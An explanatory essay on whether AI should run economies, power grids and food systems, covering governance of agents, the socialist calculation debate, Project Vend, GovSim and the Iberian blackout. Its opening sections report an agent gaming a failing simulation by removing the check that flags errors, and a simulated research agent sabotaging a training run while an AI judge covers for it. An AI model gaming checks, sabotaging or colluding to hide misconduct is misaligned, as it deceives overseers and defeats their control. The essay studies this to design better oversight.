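DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that one reason people trust human operators is that operators know they may lose a job or a career if they misuse their authority. An AI system has no career to lose, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off, the serious consequences fall on the people around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

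His main example is an agent assigned to fix a failing physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening the error limit or removing the check that keeps reporting a problem. Either would complete the task and hide the evidence that the result was wrong. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would have to consider the chance of being caught. Suing the laboratory or the vendor afterwards gives both a reason to be careful next time, but it doesn't stop the agent when it chooses the shortcut.

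DeBardeleben therefore wants organisations to govern such agents roughly as they govern critical infrastructure. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should test changes in a separate environment first, leave a record that nobody can alter, and do nothing when its authorisation is unclear. Sensitive actions need a second approval, from a person or an independent system. Operators also need to be able to reverse the agent's actions and to stop it without going through the agent itself. He admits that most of this is ordinary reliability engineering, and sees that as an advantage.

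A second approval helps only if the second reviewer notices different things. In simulations Anthropic ran in 2026, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. If, for example, two reviewers each miss one harmful action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about one in nineteen. DeBardeleben proposes giving reviewers different tasks, information and software. He claims only that this reduces risk, since one attacker or one faulty tool could still mislead them all.

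DeBardeleben's examples come from scientific computing, where operators can often restore yesterday's settings. Changes to vital systems vary much more in how easily they can be undone. A grid operator may be able to reverse a switching order within seconds, but a farmer who has planted the wrong crop must wait for another season, and nobody can restore last year's climate. DeBardeleben says that the trust a system needs depends on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. By that test, it might be reasonable to let a network make small grid adjustments on its own, but never to let it act alone on a plan to cool the planet.

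### Whether limits would last

Kulveit and colleagues expect operators to loosen limits like these. Human oversight takes time and money, so a company that drops it can undercut competitors that keep it. The researchers propose some limits themselves, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to "serve mostly as stopgaps".

Competition can push companies to drop human oversight, as a simple game shows. Suppose two food distributors each require a person to approve large orders. If both keep the rule, each earns 10. If one drops it, that company earns 12 and its rival earns 6. If both drop it, accidents become more common and each earns 8. Whatever the other company does, each gains 2 by dropping the rule, so both drop it and earn 8 instead of 10. A regulator can prevent this with a fine, but the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 2.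 If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine must be more than 10, which is the full amount each company earns when both keep the rule.

Many specialists take this kind of competition seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. A race in which AI developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that, without new safeguards, such a race would cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they put the chance at 10 percent or less. These are opinions, and they concern AI developers more than the companies that run grids or food supplies. But the experts evidently thought some safeguards would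 help despite competition.

The best reply on behalf of limits is that competition is weaker in some sectors than in others. A regional grid usually has a single operator, which has no rival to undercut it and already answers to a regulator. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as DeBardeleben recounts. But this restriction applied to one company under one government, which lifted it after a short time. Limits will be much harder to keep in shipping or finance, and hardest between countries, because no regulator has authority over them.

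The same pressure would also act on a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people lose to a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and they would lose more by refusing a useful network altogether than by supervising it. But a ban may be easier to enforce, because an inspector can tell more easily whether a machine is in control than whether the person approving its actions is paying attention. Limits can also weaken without pressure from a rival. An operator might widen an agent's permissions a little each month, with a good reason each time, which is why DeBardeleben wants auditors to look at long sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

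### What each position predicts

None of these writers answers all of the questions below, but their arguments imply different answers.

| Question | Hand over control | Refuse | Hand over within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a network know enough to run an economy? | Yes, with enough data and computing power | No, because too much knowledge stays with people | Enough for narrow tasks, with people choosing the goals |
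| Can automatic controllers keep a grid stable? | Yes, and better than people can | Only until faults combine in a way nobody foresaw | Yes in normal operation, but people must direct a crisis |
| Who could set a climate target, and could anyone stop the machinery? | A network could find a good target and would seldom need stopping | Nobody could set it fairly, and people would try to stop it too late | Governments could set it, but should avoid steps they can't reverse |
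| Could people take over if food systems failed? | They would rarely have to | No, once machines had done the work for long enough | Yes, if they kept practising |
| Would connected systems fail together? | Less often, because the network would react sooner | More often, and over a wider area | It depends on whether operators keep the systems separate |
| What can testing, proof and inspection show? | Enough to compare a network with human managers | Too little about rare disasters, and nothing about lost influence | Enough to justify small steps that people can undo |

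## Whether a network can know enough to run an economy

Economists had much the same argument about human planners in the socialist calculation debate. It began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a government that owned every factory, mine and field would have no sensible way to decide how to use them. A network in charge of an economy would do the planners' job with far more computing power. Whether that power would help depends on what the planners lacked.

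### Prices for things nobody sells

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that a socialist state could handle simple preferences. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and a government can decide whether it prefers the wine or 500 hectolitres of oil. People could also swap their rations, so cigars would have a price in cigarettes.

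Planners have trouble valuing the inputs to production, such as steel, land and skilled work. Mises imagined them choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Each option takes a different mixture of inputs over many years, and the planners need a common unit to add them up. In a market, that unit is money. Firms bid against each other for steel, so its price reflects what other people could have done with it. A state that owns all the steel never buys or sells any, so steel has no price, and the planners can't tell whether the dam would waste it.

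Mises conceded that market prices leave some things out. A calculation of whether a waterworks will be profitable can't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except as lost tourist trade. He thought people could weigh such things directly once they knew the cost in money. But he insisted that without prices for steel and coal, rational planning was impossible, not just difficult.

### A plan with two products

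A very small economy shows where he went too far. It makes bread and soap, and it has 4 days of labour and 6 units of energy. A crate of bread takes 1 day and 2 units of energy, and a crate of soap takes 1 day and 1 unit. The planner believes that people value a crate of bread at 3 and a crate of soap at 2. With *x* crates of bread and *y* crates of soap, the planner's problem is to

maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

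with *x* + *y* ≤ 4 (labour) and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 6 (energy)

Mathematicians call this a linear program. There is always a best plan at one of the corners where the limits meet, so the planner has to compare only a few candidates:

| Plan | Labour used | Energy used | Value if soap is worth 2 | Value if soap is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bread, 4 soap | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 bread, 2 soap | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
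| 3 bread, no soap | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

If soap is worth 2, the best plan is 2 crates of each product, worth 10 in total. The planner can then calculate prices for labour and energy, although nobody has traded either. With a fifth day of labour, the best plan would be 1 crate of bread and 4 of soap, worth 11. With a seventh unit of energy, it would be 3 of bread and 1 of soap, also worth 11. Labour and energy therefore each have a shadow price of 1, which is the amount that one more unit adds to the total. The planner can use shadow prices in the way Mises wanted market prices to be used. For example, if an engineer proposed a third product that took 2 days of labour and 1 unit of energy, the planner would know that it was worth making only if its value was more than 3.

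So prices for labour and energy can be calculated. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) recounts that the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown this for a whole economy before Mises wrote. A planner with complete information would have to solve the same equations that a perfectly competitive market satisfies.

The planner still needs a source for these numbers, though. Suppose people value soap at only 1. The best plan is then three crates of bread and no soap, worth 9, while the original plan is worth 8. The shadow prices were wrong too. The new plan leaves one day of labour unused, so extra labour is worth nothing, while an extra unit of energy is worth 1.5. The original plan's arithmetic is correct, so it would pass verification, but it would fail validation because it used the wrong value for soap.

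### Lange's reply

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in 1936 with a scheme that Jacek Kochanowicz describes in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Shoppers would buy consumer goods in an ordinary market. State-owned firms would have to produce as cheaply as they could, using inputs priced by a Central Planning Board. The board would raise the price of any input that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up, so planners wouldn't have to know what people valued or solve any equations.

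In the bread and soap economy, the board might start with a price of 0.5 for labour and 1 for energy. Bread would cost 2.5 to make and sell for 3, while soap would cost 1.5 and sell for 2. Every manager would want to expand, and together they would ask for more than the 4 days of labour available. The board would raise the price of labour until it reached 1, when both products would only just cover their costs. The board would then have found the shadow price of labour without seeing a recipe for bread or soap. If people later wanted less soap, its price in the shops would fall and managers would make less of it.

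Lange's scheme, which no country has tried, is a control loop that acts through prices, so delays can make it overshoot. Fast markets can also be unstable. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

According to Kochanowicz, Friedrich Hayek asked in 1940 what would stop factory managers from cheating. A manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's report has reason to understate what the factory can do. The planning board could check, but it would need a great many inspectors. A network that relied on people's reports would have the same problem.

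### Hayek and the man on the spot

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that Lange's side had misunderstood the problem. If planners had all the relevant facts, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". But nobody has all the facts, because they are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper knows which cargo boats are about to sail half empty. These facts may be useful for only a day, and they are lost when a statistician adds them up. A table might show that a region has 300 lorries, but not that 40 of them are on the wrong side of a flooded bridge. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

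Local people also need to coordinate their decisions, and Hayek thought prices let them do this with very little information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then use less of it, makers of substitutes produce more, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek claimed only that people would "move in the right direction", not that the result would be perfect.

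Later writers often attribute a stronger argument to Hayek. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), for example, describes the knowledge he had in mind as "often tacit", meaning that people have it as a skill they can't easily put into words. A baker may feel when dough is ready without being able to explain how. Hayek never used the word "tacit" in 1945, and most of his examples are facts that someone could now type into a phone.

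The hardest knowledge for a planner to collect is knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows how many people would buy a new kind of soap at a given price until someone offers it to them. Hayek came close to this point when he wrote of knowledge being "constantly communicated and acquired". The economist Don Lavoie developed it further, arguing, in Cottrell and Cockshott's summary, that the planners' difficulty is that they can't write down the equations, not that they have too many to solve.

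A network could learn some of this. Sensors can find the idle machine, and a model trained on enough video might learn to judge dough. But to learn the demand for something nobody has sold, the network would have to experiment on the public, which Halpern objected to. Companies also experiment on the public, but a company that guesses wrong loses its own money, and its customers can go elsewhere.

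### How much computing a plan needs

Part of the debate was about the number of equations. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. He repeats a joke by a colleague, Nikolai Fedorenko, that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a fully balanced plan for the following year. Maltsev fiercely opposed socialism and the joke isn't a measurement, but we can estimate how the amount of computing needed grows.

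Suppose an economy has 10 million goods, and the planner wants firms to produce enough of everything, including the steel for the machines that make steel. This means solving a system with one equation per good. A textbook method for solving *n* equations of this kind takes roughly *n*³ steps, or 10²¹ here. A computer that performed 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about 12 days.

There is a much quicker way. Most goods need only a few others directly, and nobody needs an aircraft engine to make soap. If each good has 100 direct inputs, the planner can list the inputs, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on until the additions become negligible:

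steps = goods × direct inputs per good × rounds

With 50 rounds this comes to 50 billion steps, and the same computer could finish them in a tiny fraction of a second. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour socialist planning, claimed in 1993 that the computers of the day were adequate if programmers chose their algorithms carefully. They would value each product by the hours of labour needed to make it and let consumers' choices guide how much to produce.

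A plan that balances may still be a bad one, and finding the best plan is harder. For one well-known family of methods, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps grows roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods raises the limit about 32 billion times, so in the worst case a calculation that took one second could take 1,000 years. Practical problems are usually much easier, and a planner could settle for a plan that is close to the best.

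But there are more goods than products, because the planner has to treat the same product at a different place or time as a different good. A loaf in Leeds on Monday is no use to someone in Cardiff on Friday. With 10 million products, 1,000 places and 52 weeks, there are 520 billion quantities to choose. Lange came to believe that a computer could solve his equations in less than a second, though he accepted that some economies might be too complicated for any machine. Better algorithms and hardware have strengthened his case that the equations can be solved, but they don't correct wrong inputs, such as the wrong value for soap.

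### Project Cybersyn

Chile made the best-known attempt to collect an economy's figures quickly enough to be useful. In 1971 President Salvador Allende's government was nationalising much of the country's industry and hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run it. Beer admired Ashby and wanted factories to solve most of their own problems so that the centre wouldn't have to. His team called the project Cybersyn.

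Factories sent figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, a network for exchanging typed messages. A mainframe program there compared each new figure with the factory's past record and estimated whether an unusual figure was a one-day blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. In Beer's design, the warning went first to the factory, which had a set time to fix the problem. If it didn't, the warning went to the next level of management.

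In October 1972, truck owners opposed to the government went on strike, and food and fuel began to run short. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where supplies were low and which trucks were still running, and sent the trucks where people needed them most. This helped the government survive the strike, though Allende also had to bring military officers into his cabinet to end it. The messaging was the useful part of the project, as the statistical software was still under development and the control room shown in most photographs wasn't finished until after the strike.

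Cybersyn could only advise. It never operated a machine or set a price or a wage, and its figures often arrived late. It covered state industry, not the private firms and shops where much of the shortage was visible. Inflation had reached several hundred percent a year by 1973, and Cybersyn had no means of affecting it. The military coup that September ended the project, so nobody found out how the complete system would have performed. The strike is better evidence for giving people on the spot a way to talk to each other than for central control, a conclusion Hayek could have accepted.

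### Whether AI changes the answer

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can collect local knowledge and process all of it. They model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from the knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés in ways that neither manager could alone.

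If the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, the model favours letting them own the cafés, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. If AI can turn the knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. If she could obtain a fifth of it, central ownership is better when coordination raises the value by more than 60 percent.

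Headquarters also has limited attention. For a company with *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at a fifth, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model if headquarters can follow 50 cafés and λ is above about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds.

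The evidence for the model comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These examples fit the model, but retailers can grow for many other reasons. The examples also don't test the kind of AI Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have in mind, which could do any intellectual work a person can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may survive where data are scarce, where signals take too long to travel or where the law requires a person. They still expect much more centralisation and warn that political power could follow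 economic power, which is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

AI could also move knowledge from the center to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters often has the hard-to-copy skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the branches follow a manual. A café owner with a good enough AI might not need a headquarters. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of companies can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

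A very large, well-planned company is weak evidence that anyone could plan a whole economy, for a reason Mises gave in 1920. He wrote that the state-run enterprises of his day could keep sensible accounts because each was an "oasis" surrounded by a market. The same is true of Walmart, which plans its stock centrally but pays market prices for goods, fuel and labour, and can see what its rivals charge. A network that replaced every company would have no outside prices to use.

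A network might also reduce the knowledge it depends on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a mathematical model in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. If they follow an AI agent's recommendations instead, they put in less effort and so add less. In an economy run by a network, the man on the spot might stop noticing the idle machine because that was no longer his job.

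### An AI agent runs a shop

In the closest thing to a practical test so far, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Its instructions, some of which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to keep its balance from falling below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

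Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, better research tools and a record of what each item had cost. The business largely stopped having weekly losses, and it expanded to New York and London. One of the simplest and most effective changes was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

Adding a second AI agent as a manager to approve financial decisions helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. DeBardeleben's proposal for independent reviewers tries to avoid this weakness.

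Only some of the remaining failures involved the local knowledge central to Hayek's argument. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for January's onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anyone can look that law up, but neither agent did so at the right moment. Claudius did lack local knowledge when an employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the AI manager. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that another employee was the new chief executive. A human shopkeeper in the same office would probably have known who was joking. Anthropic blames many of the failures on training that makes its models eager to help.

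The staff were trying to trick the agent, which made this shop harder to run than most. But people also helped a lot by stacking the shelves, confirming purchases and fixing the agents' mistakes. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which might do better. But even a perfect agent would be working inside a market, where it could look up what other sellers charged for tungsten.

### Agents that share a lake

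Running an economy also means stopping people from using up what they share. Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can do this. Depending on the version, the agents fish the same lake, graze sheep on a common pasture, or run factories that pollute the same water. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the standard fishing version has five agents, all copies of one language model, that privately choose how much to catch each month and then talk. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and the agents try to keep it going for 12 months.

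A small difference in how much each agent catches can decide whether the fish run out. Suppose five agents share a lake that starts full, with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills by the next month. If each catches 12, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and in the third month the agents want 60 tons but only 40 are left.

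Newer studies change how the agents organise themselves. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the agents' relationships and who is connected to whom, using GPT-4.1 and three other models. It runs each combination only five times, so one collapse changes a combination's survival rate by 20 percentage points, and small differences between combinations mean little.

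In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents propose their own rules, software checks that each rule is valid, and the agents vote on it. Rules that pass stay in force in later rounds. Self-government raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five.

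The result is encouraging for routine management but discouraging for a famine, when a food system would most need good rules. It comes from a simulated lake with five agents, though, and nobody knows whether it would hold for millions of people and companies. The agents also start with instructions explaining how their world works, which no planner of a real economy has ever had.

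## Whether automatic controllers can keep a power grid stable

Power grids offer firmer evidence than a simulated lake because automatic devices have helped run real grids for generations. Most of these devices follow fixed rules and work well on ordinary days. Conditions their designers didn't foresee are a harder test. Spain and Portugal faced such conditions on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost their electricity in under 90 seconds.

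### Layers of control

Several layers share control of a power grid, each acting at its own speed. The times given here are typical and differ somewhat between countries.

| Layer | Time to respond | What it does | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Hundredths of a second to a few seconds | Disconnect a line, transformer or generator when its current or voltage passes a limit | A fixed rule in each device |
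| Voltage regulators and governors | Under a second to 30 seconds | Adjust a generator's voltage, or its power when the frequency changes | A fixed rule at each power station |
| Central frequency control | 30 seconds to several minutes | Returns the frequency to its target | A computer at the control centre |
| Dispatch | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Chooses which generators run, and how hard | Markets and planning software, with people supervising |
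| Human operators | Minutes to hours | Switch lines and other equipment, and restart the grid after a blackout | People following procedures |

When a large power station fails, governors at the other stations raise output within seconds, in proportion to the drop in frequency. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, much as the thermostat in Meadows's model leaves the room slightly cool. The control centre's computer then orders enough extra power to restore the target frequency, and the next round of dispatch replaces the emergency reserves with cheaper generators. Human operators mainly check that the grid could survive another failure.

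A relay measures the current or voltage at one point on the grid and disconnects the equipment there if the reading passes a limit. Because it relies on a local measurement, it acts quickly and keeps working when communications fail. But it has almost no information about the rest of the grid, and disconnecting a transformer or line to save it from damage can make matters worse elsewhere.

### Why people can't balance a grid by hand

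Conventional power stations contain heavy rotors that all spin in step. If one station fails, customers keep using the same amount of power, so the missing energy comes from the remaining rotors, which slow down. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), a guide from the Texas grid operator, describes this stored energy with the inertia constant *H*, which is the energy in the rotors divided by the machines' rated power. If *H* is 4 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the machines produce in 4 seconds at full power.

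A rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 percent gives up about 2 percent of its energy. This is where the 2 in the swing equation comes from:

rate of frequency change = *f* × (lost power ÷ system size) ÷ (2*H*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe. If *H* is 4 and the grid loses 5 percent of its supply, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.31 Hz a second. With no other response, it reaches 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds, so an operator who spent three seconds reading the alarm would have about 0.2 seconds left to act. At 49 Hz, automatic devices in continental Europe start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

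Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotors, so a grid that relies more on them usually has a lower *H*. If *H* is 2, the same loss takes the frequency to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, studied what would happen if the continent's grid split into pieces. It used a threshold of 1 Hz a second for the rate of frequency change, and also checked whether a slower fall could still take the frequency outside the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. By the swing equation, a grid would have to lose 16 percent of its supply to reach 1 Hz a second if its *H* were 4, but only 8 percent if its *H* were 2.

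Machines therefore have to act alone in this layer, but their rule can be as simple as "when the frequency falls, produce more". People choose the settings in advance and can test a governor on a workbench.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Learned controllers have more to offer in the slower layers, where operators decide how to route power. When a line carries too much current, it overheats and eventually a relay disconnects it. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Operators can often relieve a line by switching off another one or by changing how the equipment in a substation is connected. This costs very little, but there are many possible configurations. A substation with six connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join its equipment) has 32 ways to divide the connections between the bars. Ten such substations together have about a million billion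 combinations.

The French grid operator RTE started a series of contests, called Learning to Run a Power Network, to test whether software could find good combinations of actions. Each contestant's program runs a simulated grid and tries to keep it going while demand changes and lines fail. Most of the programs use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives points for the results, and gradually favours the actions that score higher. In the 2020 contest, a simulated opponent caused some of the failures by attacking the grid. In 2023 the organisers also let the programs use energy storage and cut back wind and solar power. Each simulated step usually represents five minutes, so the contests test the work of a control room, not the split-second balancing that governors do.

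In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) uses the contest software to test a runtime monitor called a shield. Before the controller acts, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If the simulation predicts that any line will carry more than 98 percent of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing for that step. Malik also tries a hierarchy in which a learned policy proposes a general change to the grid's layout and a lower layer carries it out.

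Malik trained the controllers on a small grid with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In a stress test, the simulator disconnected a line and each controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps, about 17 hours of simulated time. Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. A peak loading of 1 means the busiest line has reached its limit.

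| Controller | Steps survived in the stress test | Peak loading in the stress test | Actions blocked per run in the stress test | Peak loading on the larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | No shield | 0.88 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 0.91 |
| Hierarchy | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.98 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

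In the stress test, the single policy lasted three times as long with the shield. Malik describes the shield as a hard limit on overloads, but the busiest line still reached an average peak of 1.14, well over its limit. This is probably because the shield responds to a dangerous proposed action by doing nothing. After a line fails, its neighbours may already be overloaded, so doing nothing is dangerous too, and there may be no safe action for a monitor to switch to.

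The test on the larger grid shows much less than Malik claims. All four controllers survived all 200 steps, including the single policy with no shield, and the best peak loading was only 0.01 better than that policy's, so the test can't show which design transfers best. One passage of the paper also lists 118 buses for this grid and another lists 59 lines, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. A drafting note about replacing two figures is still in the text. The stress test used only 20 runs, so someone else should repeat it before anyone relies on the numbers.

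The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the grid, an advantage no real shield would have. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for that simulator. Even a shield with certified logic would be only as good as the substitute.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the training itself by having a large language model review the controller's worst moments and suggest better switching actions. A simulator checks each suggestion before it goes into the training data. On simulated grids with 36 and 118 buses, the resulting controllers kept the grid running longer than the controllers they were compared with, and had fewer overloads and voltage problems. However, the training only discourages voltage problems, so the controller can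 still choose an action that breaks a limit.

### A grid can pass the contest and still be unstable

The contests mainly reward programs for avoiding overloaded lines. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, point out that a grid without overloads can still be unstable. Generators in different regions can swing against each other, sending power back and forth. These swings usually die away, but in a poorly damped grid they last a long time or grow.

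Engineers measure this with the damping ratio:

damping ratio = −σ ÷ √(σ² + ω²)

Here ω is how fast the power swings, and σ is how fast the swing grows, which is negative when the swing dies away. If a swing repeats every five seconds, its size halves in about 11 seconds at a damping ratio of 0.05 and in about 5.5 seconds at a ratio of 0.1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained an agent to both prevent overloads and damp swings. The agent gained points for damping and lost points for every overloaded line, for every overload that would follow if a single line failed, and for expensive changes to the generators. They generated 60,000 simulated episodes with random changes in demand and kept 500 for testing. The agent damped swings much better than one trained only to avoid overloads, and caused almost no extra overloads.

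This is a sensible correction to the contests, though the test grid had only nine buses. The researchers also invented the changes in demand, because they had no representative records of real ones.

### AI in control rooms today

System operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, which helps them decide how much reserve to keep. RAND found that they also use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, and most of the newer tools give advice. A bad forecast usually passes through a person or a dispatch program before it affects the grid, and reserves exist partly to cover such errors, but a bad switching order has no similar protection. Malik writes that reinforcement learning is still used only to a limited extent to control real grids. The evidence for learned controllers therefore comes almost entirely from simulation.

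### The Iberian blackout

Fixed rules can also fail badly. The Iberian blackout affected about 55 million people and was the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

The cause involves reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between generators, lines and machines in every cycle of an alternating current. It does no useful work, but equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, explains in his 2026 lecture *Iberian blackout* that a power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current and produces it when it carries a light one. Taking load off a line can therefore raise the voltage.

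At 12:03 that day, the power in the Iberian grid began to swing. The panel traced this to the electronics that connect generators to the grid in one part of southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. At 12:19 a slower swing began between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting power lines (ten of them at 400 kV, according to Bialek) and reducing Spain's exports to France. The swings died away, but the lines now carried less current, so the voltage rose. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

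From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds, and the voltage rose further. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so the cut also reduced how much they absorbed. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses a typical proportion, about 0.2, to estimate this reduction at around 100 MVAr.

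At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption. About 19 seconds later, relays near Badajoz disconnected 727 MW, and a further 928 MW disconnected within the next two seconds. Each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and a few seconds later the whole Iberian system collapsed.

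A simplified formula shows why such a cascade can be small or unlimited. Suppose that each unit of absorption the grid loses causes the loss of *g* more units on average. Then:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, the total is twice the first loss. If it is 0.9, the total is ten times the first loss, and if it is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. A wider gap between the normal voltage and the voltage at which relays act makes *g* smaller. Spain had left a very small gap, because its 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV and some generators were allowed to disconnect above that voltage. Most of Europe limits 400 kV grids to 420 kV.

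### Which automatic actions helped

*Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the 472-page report, describes several automatic systems that worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse, or even contributed to it.

| Automatic action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants kept reactive power in proportion to output | Harmful: they absorbed less just as the voltage rose |
| Overvoltage relays disconnected plants | Protected equipment, but spread the cascade |
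| Load shedding cut off customers when the frequency fell | Meant to help, but raised the voltage further |
| The direct-current link to France held its exports constant | Probably harmful: it took power from a grid that was running short |
| Relays disconnected the other lines to France | Helpful: the rest of Europe was almost unaffected |

Load shedding, or cutting off customers, is the right response when a grid has too little power, and the swing equation shows why it has to happen quickly. But it also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduces the current in the lines that supply those customers. Engineers had designed the scheme for a different kind of emergency, and according to Bialek, both effects pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more generators.

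Some devices didn't follow their specifications. The panel found relays with limits lower than the rules required, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. The blackout therefore involved both equipment that didn't meet the rules (a failure of verification) and equipment that met rules unsuited to the grid (a failure of validation).

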